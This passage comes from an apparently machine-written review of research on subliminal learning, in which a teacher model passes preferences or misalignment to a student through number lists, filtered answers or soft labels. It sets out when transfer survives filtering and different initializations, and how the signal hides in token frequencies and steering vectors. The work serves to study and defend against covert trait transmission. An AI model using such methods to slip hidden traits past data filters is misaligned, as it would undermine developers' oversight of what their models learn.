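which is at right angles to $g_t$. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is less surprising than it may sound, since the change removes exactly the part of each step that would improve digit reading to first order. But larger steps can also change a network through curvature, and the result shows that curvature did not teach these students to read digits. It also shows that a student can imitate these outputs without acquiring the trait, if someone already knows the trait well enough to compute its gradient.

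*Liminal training*, a defence that only weakened the agreement, worked poorly. It penalizes a student for moving away from its original outputs, then gradually removes the penalty. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, it slowed the students' progress at first, but they caught up as the penalty faded and finished at 49.0%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why such a weak signal lasts. They split the student's change on a given digit image into three parts. The first has the same form as in the single-step argument, so it is never negative. The other two come from the change in the Jacobian during training and from what the teacher learned from other images. Li and colleagues argue that these two behave like noise and average out, while the first accumulates. Their own measurements, which are noisy but consistently positive, fit this account,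 but the averaging out is an assumption about training that doesn't follow from the algebra. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) avoids this assumption by adding up the contributions over the whole run. The student ends up further along the trait's direction if the sum of the aligned contributions exceeds the size of everything else combined. This is certainly true, but the condition can be checked only after the student is trained.

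The signal also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the shared start. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhang and Chen trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer and varied the teacher's learning rate. As the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy first rose, because a better teacher left a stronger signal, and then fell. They read the theorem as a local result, which covers a first step near the shared start but not a whole training run. When the teacher is far away, many changes in weights can reproduce its auxiliary outputs, and the student may find one that doesn't help with digits. By this reasoning, the theorem guarantees little for a commercial teacher that has had extensive post-training, even if the student starts from the same base model.

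The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most of these experiments used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. This rescaling can break the guarantee. In the two-weight model, suppose the teacher had moved by $(1, -0.5)$. A student with the same start would take a plain step of $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose inner product with the teacher's change is 0.25. If an optimizer made the second weight's step ten times larger, the inner product would be −2. The digit experiments nevertheless work with either optimizer. In language models, Blank and colleagues found that transfer comes more easily with Adam than with plain gradient descent, though one might expect the reverse from the theorem alone.

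### Changes that the outputs do not register

The student can follow only the part of the teacher's change that affects the outputs it imitates. If the teacher in the two-weight model had moved by $(1, -1)$, its output on the input $(1, 1)$ would not have changed, so $JD$ would be zero and a student with the same start would learn nothing. The original teacher moved by $(1, 0.5)$, and only part of that change affects its output on $(1, 1)$. A student that starts at $(0, 0)$ and trains until it matches this teacher perfectly ends at $(0.75, 0.75)$. On a new input, $(1, -1)$, the teacher's output is 0.5 and the student's is 0. The student therefore does not acquire any trait that depends on the difference between the two weights, even though the two models started in the same place and agree on all the training data.

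Zhang and Chen found something similar in trained networks. They first taught a network to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. To make the teacher, they trained a copy of this network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started as another copy of the original network and learned to imitate only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. With only four hidden units, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. The effect was smaller in wider networks and almost absent in two small convolutional networks (a type designed for images).

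To explain the difference, Zhang and Chen estimated how much of the teacher's trait-related change a student could recover from the outputs available to it. The estimate was about 45% for the four-unit network, using all 5,000 digit images, and 93% for a wider network, using auxiliary outputs on noise. The usual MNIST design therefore favours transfer. A student that imitates a teacher's ordinary outputs may recover much less of the change, even if both models started from the same weights.

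Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested whether the student's first step can predict the eventual transfer. For each of 54 kinds of noise image, he computed the cosine between that step and the teacher's total change, which requires no training of the student. Ranking the kinds of noise by this cosine gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the students' final accuracy (rank correlation 0.95). Neither the size of the first step nor how well the student eventually matched the auxiliary outputs was a useful predictor.

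In a further test, Madl made the predictions before training the students. For noise made up of fine detail, the accuracy predicted from the cosine was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected such noise to transfer little because digits are mostly smooth shapes. This strongly supports the gradient-step argument in small networks whose teachers have not moved far. For teachers that had moved further, the linear approximation was less accurate, and the cosine between the predicted and actual first steps fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Madl found the measure unreliable for language models and does not recommend it as a safety check for them.

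Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of auxiliary outputs from one to somewhere between five and ten, then levelled off. Random noise inputs transferred more than real images of digits did, perhaps because noise exercises more of the network.

In another test of the same idea, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a preference for cats generated training data for students that started from the same model. A student named cats in 90.8% of its answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on replies to random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. The medical data consisted of about 10,000 answers to only 30 questions, so the weaker transfer might be due to repetition, which reduced transfer in other experiments, rather than to the subject matter. The result may therefore be less reassuring for developers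 who train on ordinary prose.

### Sampled tokens and prompted teachers

A language model's outputs are probabilities, so its students rarely learn by reducing squared error. Madl gives the version of the argument for soft labels. Let $z$ now be the scores that the model converts into probabilities $p$ for the next token. The student's first step becomes

$$s = \eta\, J^\top H J D, \qquad H = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

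For any list of score changes $u$, $u^\top H u$ is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the guarantee still holds.

With hard labels, the student trains only on the token that the teacher sampled. Let $u = JD$ be the changes that training made to the teacher's scores, and let $\bar u$ be their average under $p$. If the teacher samples token $y$, the inner product of the student's step with $D$ is $\eta(u_y - \bar u)$, which is negative whenever training raised the score of $y by less than the average. A single token, or even a small dataset, can therefore move the student away from the teacher's trait.

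The guarantee still holds on average over the tokens the teacher might write. Let $v$ be the variance of $u$. The average of $u_y - \bar u$ over those tokens is approximately $v$, and its typical spread is $\sqrt{v}$. If the tokens were independent, $N$ of them would give a total signal of about $Nv$ with sampling noise of about $\sqrt{Nv}$, so the signal would exceed the noise only when $N$ was larger than about $1/v$. For example, if the teacher's training typically moved its scores by 0.01, $v$ would be 0.0001, and the student would need about 10,000 tokens for the signal to equal the noise. Tokens in real text are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a faint trait should need much more data with hard labels than with soft ones.

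Filtering complicates this further because the remaining tokens are no longer a fair sample of what the teacher would write. Part of the student's step therefore moves it towards text that passes the filter, and that part may point in any direction relative to the trait. A control student trained on similarly filtered text helps separate the filter's effect from the teacher's.

Experiments confirm the difference between hard and soft labels. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) had a misaligned teacher answer harmless requests and filtered out any misaligned answers. Students that started from the original aligned model became more misaligned when they matched the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels) than when they trained on its sampled answers (hard labels).

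The gap can nearly vanish if the teacher has changed a lot. In one experiment with Pythia-410M, Madl trained teachers to favour a particular word and excluded that word from the students' training. Students that imitated only the teacher's most likely token gave the favoured word an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for students that learned from soft labels. These teachers had changed so much that even their most likely tokens carried the preference, which corresponds to a large $v$ in the calculation above.

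The theorem doesn't strictly cover the best-known experiments. In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from a system prompt, so its weights were the same as the student's and $D$ was zero. The argument applies only if the prompt changes the model's outputs in much the same way as some small change in its weights would, both on lists of numbers and on questions about animals. This may well be approximately true, but it is a further assumption that the theorem doesn't support.

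### Students with a different start

The argument's inner product pairs each weight in the student with the same weight in the teacher. Models with different architectures have no such pairing. With Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, for example, $D$ and the student's step have different lengths, so their inner product is undefined.

Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, but if they start from different random weights, matching them one to one may be meaningless. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 256 units has more than $10^{500}$ such orderings. Unit 17 in one network might respond to vertical strokes, while unit 17 in the other responds to loops or to no recognizable feature. The theorem depends on a shared start because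 it gives the weights a common meaning.

It is still possible to compare what the two networks do. Li and colleagues write the argument in terms of outputs: with a shared start, the change in the student's class outputs is proportional to

$$M M^\top \left(-\nabla \ell\right)$$

where $-\nabla \ell$ is the change in class outputs that would most reduce the teacher's loss, and $M$ describes how training on the auxiliary outputs affects the class outputs. A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can never reverse a direction. With different starts, the two factors come from different networks and the product can do anything. The student's error also includes every difference between the two networks that existed before the teacher learned its trait, like the second term in the two-weight example.

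In some tests, transfer seems to disappear when the student and teacher have different initializations. When Li and colleagues used 20 auxiliary outputs, students that shared their teacher's initialization reached 75.2%, while those that didn't reached 9.5%. They conclude that a shared initialization is strictly required for transfer. Madl found the same pattern, and correctly predicted from the gradients that students of a teacher with a different seed would do no better than chance.

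Brockers and colleagues show why such results are weaker evidence than they seem. They separate the network into its hidden layers and two *heads*, the final layers of weights that turn the last hidden layer into class outputs and auxiliary outputs. The student trains only on auxiliary outputs, so its class head never changes. If that head starts at random and independently of the teacher's, every way of matching its ten outputs to the ten digits is equally likely. Average accuracy must then be exactly 10%, however much the hidden layers have learned, though a single student can score above 20% by luck. In the tests by Li and colleagues and by Madl, the students' whole network, including the class head, started from different weights than the teacher's. Those students would have scored at chance on average even if their hidden layers had learned everything the teacher's had.

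Brockers and colleagues then randomized one part of the student at a time. Randomizing the hidden layers made transfer less efficient, but enough auxiliary outputs restored it. Randomizing the auxiliary head severely reduced transfer, and randomizing the class head eliminated it. Transfer also occurred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, and when only the student was a convolutional network, as long as the two started with the same heads.

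In the most favourable case, students with entirely new hidden layers averaged 96.82% accuracy, compared with 96.86% for their teachers. These students matched 500 auxiliary outputs on five million noise images, and the experimenters kept the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head fixed. The last hidden layer had only 256 units, so 500 outputs from it are enough to reconstruct the whole layer. The student could learn to reproduce the teacher's hidden layer, and the class head they shared could then classify the digits from it. This is close to ordinary distillation through an unusual set of outputs. The result doesn't depend on the first step agreeing with $D$, so the gradient-step argument neither predicts it nor rules it out. But it is a counterexample to the claim that a trait can pass only if the models share all their starting weights.

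Transfer through shared heads has limits of its own. A student that is too narrow can't reproduce the teacher's hidden layer, while one that is too wide tends to memorize the noise images without learning anything that carries over to digits. Transfer also falls as the number of classes grows. If the student's auxiliary head differs slightly from the teacher's, Brockers and colleagues calculate that the agreement between the two models' early changes shrinks by a factor of at least

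$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the size of the difference relative to the head's own weights. The formula assumes a small difference and a shared start in the hidden layers, and it matched the measurements well for the first hidden layer but less well for the second.

Even a completely shared start isn't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer to thousands of units, the heads drifted during training and the student's accuracy collapsed, although the teacher still performed well.

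It is unclear how much of this applies to language models from different families. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary layer, which turns the last hidden layer into scores for every token, serves as both heads. Models in the same family often have similar vocabulary layers. Models from different families may have different vocabularies, and there is no standard way to line up their weights, so Brockers and colleagues leave open whether transfer would occur.

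Their proof that a random class head prevents transfer offers little reassurance here, because no pretrained language model has a random output layer. A Llama model's output layer can already produce "owl" from the appropriate hidden states, regardless of who made its teacher. Neither the theorem nor the digit experiments can show whether data from a teacher in another family can change the student's hidden layers in the way transfer requires. Tang and colleagues found transfer between small models with different architectures, which suggests that it sometimes can.

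## Experiments that vary one shared property of the models at a time

Qwen and OLMo started from different random weights, learned from different text in a different order, have different architectures and vocabularies, and went through different post-training. Any of these differences might explain why Blank and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences between them. Two copies of Qwen share all of these properties, so comparing "same model" with "different model" can't show which of them matters. If only the random starting weights mattered, a developer choosing a student could get the same protection from a second training run of the teacher's own architecture as from another company's model. If the pretraining text mattered, a student from another company might be less distinct from the teacher than it seems, since much of their text comes from the same web pages.

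In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tried to separate these properties by training more than 72,000 students on number lists, using small open models. They found that a preference can pass between models that differ in initial weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture. This contradicts a common reading of the earlier experiments. For example, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the teacher and student must share an initialization. In their account, a preference alters a teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can pick up the preference from the numbers. But they inferred this from other results, and in their own experiments the student always started from the teacher's base model.

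### Near-copies of one small model

The Pythia models suit this kind of test because their developer, EleutherAI, released the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents, and *PolyPythias* provides 154 checkpoints for each of its runs. Some of the suite's 160-million-parameter variants differ from the original only in the order of the text ("data-seed"), some should differ only in their initial weights ("weight-seed"), and others differ in both.

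Tang and colleagues varied the corpus by using models from *DataDecide* (2025), which pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 corpora. They took billion-parameter OLMo models trained on three of these corpora, in some cases with more than one seed.

Before using the weight-seed models, Tang and colleagues discovered that they did not differ in initialization. EleutherAI's download page for *PolyPythias* says they differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their initial weights, and the weights saved at step 0 do differ, as independent random draws should. By step 1, however, every weight matches the original exactly, so something must have reset them. To confirm that the finished models came from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues checked spare rows in the embedding table that correspond to no real token. Training shrinks these rows but does not change their direction.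 In the finished models, the rows still point in the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine above 0.99999999.

After the reset, the optimizer still kept its running averages of the gradients from the discarded weights, and these changed the first real update considerably. The cosine similarity between this update and the original model's first update was only 0.67, although two models with the same weights and the same text should have agreed almost exactly. By the end of pretraining, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original as models that had seen the text in a different order. Preferences also passed between them and the original much less easily than between two copies of the original. Someone who trusted the labels would have attributed this drop to different initial weights, even though the initial weights were the same.

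Tang and colleagues therefore pretrained two new models with different initial weights and the original data order. They also reran the original recipe with the original weights and order, to check whether their hardware and software made a difference. They did make a difference, because the team used eight GPUs and EleutherAI had used 32, which changes the order in which the computers add and round numbers. Transfer between one rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights and a different data order. Two models can therefore share a recipe, including the random seeds, and still show much less transfer than exact copies do. The finished pretrained weights thus seem to matter more than anything used to produce them.

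### Detecting an effect that most runs miss

Tang and colleagues made a teacher by fine-tuning a base model on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the same animal. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave the teacher an opening like "Here is a number sequence:" followed by 10 to 20 random numbers, and let it continue. They filtered the results and trained each student on 10,000 sequences. They then measured the probability that the student gave to the animal's name as the next word, averaged over 50 new sentences. Measuring the probability reveals changes that would be hard to see in a sample of answers.

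They didn't know in advance which training settings would produce transfer between different models, so they tried many. For a typical pair of models, they made ten teachers with different settings and trained students from each at 30 to 56 further settings. At every student setting they also trained a control student on numbers from the teacher's base model, before it had learned the preference. A run counted as transfer only if the student's probability for the animal was higher than that of every control student for the same pair and animal:

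$$p_{\text{student}} > \max_k \; p_{\text{control},k}$$

With 56 control students, only about one run in 57 would meet this standard by luck if the teacher's preference had no effect. The standard can also detect an effect that appears at only a minority of settings, which an average could miss. To find out how many runs would meet it by luck, Tang and colleagues randomly chose which run at each setting to treat as the control and repeated the count 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs met the standard. The shuffled counts exceeded 586 only 5% of the time.

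The table gives the share of runs that counted and, for those runs only, how many percentage points higher the student's probability was than its matching control's.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
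| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. The effect is also specific to the teacher's animal. In the Pythia pairs where Tang and colleagues could check this between different models, students gained three to four points for "dog" and at most 0.1 for any other animal.

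The same figures show that transfer between Pythia and OLMo is usually small. In 86% of those runs, the student did no better than the best control, and in half of the runs where it did better, the gain was 2.5 points or less. The largest gain in 5,520 attempts was 18.9 points, and a developer who wasn't trying to pass on a preference would be unlikely to happen to choose the same settings.

Pooling the animals hides some variation. Among Pythia models that differed in both weights and order, the median gain was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.5 for lions. Even half a point may be noticeable relative to the starting rate, because the untrained Pythia-160M models gave their animals probabilities of only about 0.1 to 1.2%.

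In Pythia, sharing the teacher's initial weights helped. For the preference for dogs, students that shared the initial weights but not the data order gained about eight points more, on average, than students that shared only the data order. Sharing only the data order was no better than sharing neither. In OLMo, sharing the initial weights made no detectable difference. In both families, the largest drop was between students that started from the teacher's pretrained checkpoint and students that started from any other. The gradient theorem covers only the first group.

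Tang and colleagues also gave the same number lists to students from different bases and measured their preferences throughout training. In 70 of 72 comparisons among Pythia models, and all 15 among OLMo models, the student from the teacher's own base had the stronger preference at every measurement. Both exceptions involved one rerun of Pythia-160M as the teacher. Its numbers eventually had more effect on the original Pythia-160M, and on the other rerun, than on a copy of itself. So for a developer who trains on a teacher's text, a student from a different base is nearly always the better choice, at least for these preferences.

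These results don't necessarily conflict with the failed transfers between Qwen and OLMo chat models. Blank and colleagues ran six of those experiments. If each independently had a 14% chance of producing visible transfer, the rate for Pythia and OLMo in the table, all six would fail with probability $0.86^6$, or about 40%. The true rate for chat models could be much higher or lower, but six null results can't rule out a rate of 14%.

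There are good reasons not to apply the exact figures to commercial models. Most of the detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards and has had no instruction tuning. The traits were preferences for animals and, in a smaller set of tests, for trees and colours. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training, up to 20 passes through the data, which damaged the students' language ability. In one set of 20-pass experiments with a shared base, loss on ordinary text rose by about 1 to 4 nats per token in the students that acquired the preference. An increase of one nat means the model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 37% of its former probability, so even the low end would make a product much worse. The damage doesn't explain the preference, because control students suffered similar damage without acquiring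 it. Transfer was also statistically detectable after much shorter training, and in OLMo-1B the training barely affected language ability.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

With soft labels, the advantage of a different student largely disappeared. Tang and colleagues used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it. The student received the opening of a document from the Pile and continued it. At each position, training moved the student's probabilities $p_S$ towards the teacher's, $p_T$, by reducing

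$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The student never saw a word that the teacher had written. A filter also excluded any continuation that named an animal or used a word associated with one.

The teachers in these experiments had learned their preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents on unrelated subjects, each mentioning in passing that people love bears (or another animal). Control students learned from a teacher trained on similar documents without animals. Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student had a stronger preference than its control, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

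The preference also passed between models of different sizes and families. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the average gain was clearly above zero and at least two percentage points. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference from the other model than from a teacher built from its own base. The difference was about 30 points when AMD-OLMo-1B, from the chip company AMD, taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. A stronger preference in the teacher can't fully explain this, because in five of the 13 pairs the other model's preference was weaker than the same-base teacher's.

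Most of the 30 pairs, however, match different sizes of Pythia. Two match Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and only four match models from different developers, always Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B. The preference passed from teacher to student in all four, but that is a narrow basis for a claim about model families in general.

How well the signal was hidden is also debatable. The text contained no bears, but the student still received the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position. One such teacher had words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as its untuned base did. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, Tang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing 43 spellings of animal names from the calculation. Transfer between two copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but did not vanish, while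 almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. A shared base therefore seemed to matter again once the obvious signal was gone, although this result comes from a single pair of sizes. Soft labels can directly raise the probability of words tied to the preference, which no filter on the text would catch. This would explain why preferences transfer so easily between models through soft labels.

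Testing the teacher's preference also doesn't show how much of it will pass to the student. When Tang and colleagues moved the remarks about bears from the end of the synthetic documents to the beginning, the teachers' preference for bears stayed about the same, but their students acquired much less of it. First-person remarks produced a stronger preference in the teachers than third-person remarks did, but a weaker one in the students.

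### Why tokenizers limit the comparison

Mismatched vocabularies are one obstacle to using soft labels across families. Another, as *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out, is that two models may split the same sentence into tokens at different points, so that the tenth token for one model covers different text from the tenth for the other. Tang and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing pairs with compatible tokenizers. Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B, for example, agree on the first 50,277 token IDs.

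When the teacher and student have different tokenizers, developers usually train on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, as Niu, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026). They propose a way to use the probabilities anyway. Suppose one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other into "unhapp" and "iness". Both models still assign a probability to the whole word, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The method finds the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models, compares the two probabilities for each stretch, and divides the correction among the student's tokens. With Qwen3-8B as teacher and a Llama-3.1-8B model as student, it raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 35.1 to 40.7. Niu and colleagues measured only abilities, so we don't yet know whether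 unwanted preferences pass between Qwen and Llama in the same way.

None of this matters much for a published dataset of text, because the student's own tokenizer splits the text again, so any model can train on it. The dataset doesn't include the teacher's probabilities, so the number-list results are a better guide than the soft-label ones to what a student might pick up from, say, the QwQ-32B answers in OpenThoughts. A different tokenizer might still weaken a signal in numbers, for instance if the teacher treats 437 as one token and the student reads it digit by digit. The Pythia and OLMo models in the number experiments had similar tokenizers, so those experiments don't show whether it does.

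### Senders and receivers

Swapping the teacher and the student can change how much of a preference the student picks up, even when both models have the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues call the teacher's base model the *sender* and the student's the *receiver*. One rerun of Pythia-160M, for example, was a strong sender to the original and to the other rerun, but received little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 corpus sent preferences comparatively well to the other two, while the Dolma model received them well.

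To find the source of this difference, Tang and colleagues tested 13 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, from step 75,000 to step 143,000, using each as teacher and as student with all the others. Number lists from the step-85,000 checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself, which was a weak student with every teacher. The model had evidently become an effective teacher before it became an effective student.

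A simple formula describes these results well. If $a_t$ is the sending strength of checkpoint $t$ and $b_s$ the receiving strength of checkpoint $s$, the transfer from $t$ to $s$ is approximately

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

This product accounts for 85 to 97% of the variation in 13 such grids, which cover ten versions of Pythia-160M and four animals. Adding a term that raises the prediction for checkpoints close together in training brings this to 95 to 98%. A formula that adds the two strengths instead of multiplying them did worse in every grid.

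If transfer is the product of the teacher's sending strength and the student's receiving strength, two models can each pass on preferences weakly to their own copies while one passes them on strongly to the other. As an invented example, suppose model A has a sending strength of 0.8 and a receiving strength of 0.2, and model B has 0.3 and 0.9. Transfer is then 0.16 from A to a copy of itself, 0.27 from B to a copy of itself, 0.72 from A to B, and 0.06 from B to A. Testing each model only on its own copies would miss the strong transfer from A to B. However, the formula was fitted to checkpoints from a single pretraining run at a time. Between separately trained models, a mismatch usually reduces transfer by much more than any difference in strengths can offset, as the 70 out of 72 comparisons showed. Tang and colleagues suggest the two strengths only as a possible explanation for the asymmetry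 between different models.

The soft-label experiments showed the same separation much earlier in training. Teachers made from a checkpoint at step 2,000 passed the preference on to students from late checkpoints in all 33 grids. Late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student at step 2,000. Models became able to pass on the preference between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to receive it between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

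Size does not reliably predict whether a model works better as a teacher or a student. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but received little from any of them. But among the models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, neither direction was clearly stronger. With number lists, average transfer between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B was about the same both ways. The roles also shifted somewhat with the animal.

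A developer checking whether a particular pair is safe therefore has to test it in the direction it will be used. Finding no transfer from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student would be little evidence about transfer from Qwen to Llama. Training length also matters. In Pythia, transfer within the same model often peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising after 20. A short test could therefore overstate how much protection a different base model would give in a longer run.

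### Number frequencies and the shuffling results

Tang and colleagues also asked what feature of the number lists carries the preference. A teacher might write certain numbers more often, or the preference might affect how each number depends on the ones before it, including those in the prompt. To separate these possibilities, they counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then took lists written by the untuned base model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had roughly the teacher's mix of numbers but did not preserve the order or context in which the teacher had used them.

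The measure is the share of the original transfer that survives. In Pythia-160M with a preference for dogs, students gave "dog" a probability of 73.0% after training on the teacher's own lists, 45.9% after the random ones, and 1.1% after the untuned model's lists, so the share is

$$\frac{45.9 - 1.1}{73.0 - 1.1} \approx 62\%$$

It ranged from 40 to 92% across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, but only from 5 to 36% in four OLMo-1B models with a preference for elephants. Which numbers are frequent also matters. When Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

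This conflicts with earlier results from larger chat models. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling keeps every number and destroys only their order and context, but it sharply reduced transfer in all three models. Both groups concluded that the structure of the sequences carries the preference. Hadley and Gultepe take the same finding as a sign that the link between a preference and its numbers is arbitrary, so even a small change to the data breaks it.

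The Pythia figures probably overstate how much of the signal is in the number frequencies. The teachers in that test had learned to stop after a single animal name, and they did the same with numbers, writing only 1.0 to 1.2 per answer on average. The random lists had about ten, so the students saw many more draws from the teacher's favourite numbers than the teacher's own answers contained. When Tang and colleagues cut the random lists to one number each, the share for dogs fell from 62% to 29%. The short answers may also explain part of the conflict with the shuffling experiments, since shuffling can't change an answer of one number. They can't explain all of it, because the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers, and their frequencies transmitted much less of the signal. In those models, more of the signal may lie in how the teacher's number relates to the ones in the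 prompt. The prompt also mattered in Pythia, where removing the example numbers from the students' prompts roughly halved the transfer.

In a grid of eight Pythia-160M checkpoints, the share that survived depended mainly on which checkpoint was the teacher and varied little among the later students. Tang and colleagues did not repeat the test between separately pretrained models, so it is still unclear whether the small amount of preference that passes from Pythia to OLMo is carried by the frequencies of particular numbers or by something subtler.

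## Studies of what carries the signal inside the models

Something inside a model must link the numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher to owls. Researchers have looked for this link in the models' vocabularies, in their internal activations and in chance features of their weights. A student from another family should not pick up the preference if the link is specific to one network, but any part of the link that the two models share could still transmit it.

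### Token entanglement and divergence tokens

A language model chooses its next token by computing a vector $h$ and giving each token $t$ the score $u_t \cdot h$, where $u_t$ is that token's fixed output vector. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, but $h$ has only 4,096 entries, so the output vectors can't all be linearly independent. If a prompt moves $h$ towards $u_{\text{owl}}$, the score of "owl" rises, and so does the score of any token whose output vector points in a similar direction.

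In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that this crowding causes subliminal learning, and called the effect *token entanglement*. As Morgulis and Hewitt restate the argument, a teacher that favours owls writes certain arbitrary tokens slightly more often, and a student that learns to write those tokens also becomes more likely to write "owl" as a side effect. Hadley and Gultepe give "Owl" and "087" as an example of an entangled pair. Training on "087" would make a student from another family more likely to write "owl" only if the two tokens were also entangled in that student's output vectors.

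Qwen doesn't fit this explanation well. It splits numbers into single digits, so it has no "087" token, yet preferences pass between copies of Qwen more reliably than between copies of most other open models. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested for entanglement without training the models, by checking whether telling a model to love an animal favours the same numbers that favour the animal when the model is told to love them. The correlation was only 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models. Prompting tests can't establish what happens during fine-tuning, but these give little reason to think that entangled pairs explain the results in Qwen.

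Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea by removing the entangled tokens from the students' training data, the preference still passed to the students. Blank and colleagues add that students with a preference for cats never say "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal, which would be odd if training had merely made the word more likely.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced most of the signal to a small fraction of positions, which they called *divergence tokens*. At most positions in a list, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same thing. Occasionally, several continuations are about equally plausible and the preference tips the choice, so one teacher might write 654 and the other 318. This finding identifies which tokens matter, but it doesn't explain why learning to write 654 should make a student prefer owls.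 It therefore can't, on its own, predict what would happen with a student from another family, which would be trained on the same 654 but might not associate it with owls.

Many models share some links between tokens, because words with related meanings tend to have similar output vectors. Madl trained teachers to favour a particular name, such as a company's, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities with that name left out of the calculation. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. The teachers had also raised the probabilities of tokens with similar output vectors, often ones with related meanings, and the preference passed to the students through these tokens. When Madl edited the name's output vector in one model so that it no longer overlapped with those of similar tokens, this effect almost disappeared.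 Random edits of the same size made no difference.

Madl concludes that this route doesn't depend on a shared initialization, since separately trained models converge on similar vocabularies of this kind. That fits Tang and colleagues' finding of easy transfer between different models through soft labels, but it explains transfer through number lists much less well.

### The steering-vector account

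A language model keeps a vector of activations for each token it processes, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that an experimenter also adds to these activations. The right one can make a model talk like a pirate or name cats as its favourite animal without changing its weights or prompt.

Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" works in much the same way. They measured the average change that it makes to the activations $h$ over many requests $x$ for numbers:

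$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt},\, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt},\, x)\big]$$

They then computed $v_{\text{student}}$, the average difference between the trained student and the untrained model when both were given the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. In control students trained on neutral numbers, the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

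Two vectors can be aligned without either causing the preference, so Blank and colleagues added and removed each one.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher's vector to a model with no cat prompt, then train a student on its numbers | The student acquires the preference |
| Remove the teacher's vector from a prompted teacher while it writes numbers | The student acquires almost none of it |
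| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model expresses the preference |
| Undo the change along the student's vector in a trained student | More than half of the preference disappears |

They found the same pattern with code and with paraphrased text. The vectors matter, but they explain only part of the effect. When Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to an unprompted Qwen, the teacher's numbers became more predictable, but the gain was only about 32% of the gain from restoring the prompt itself.

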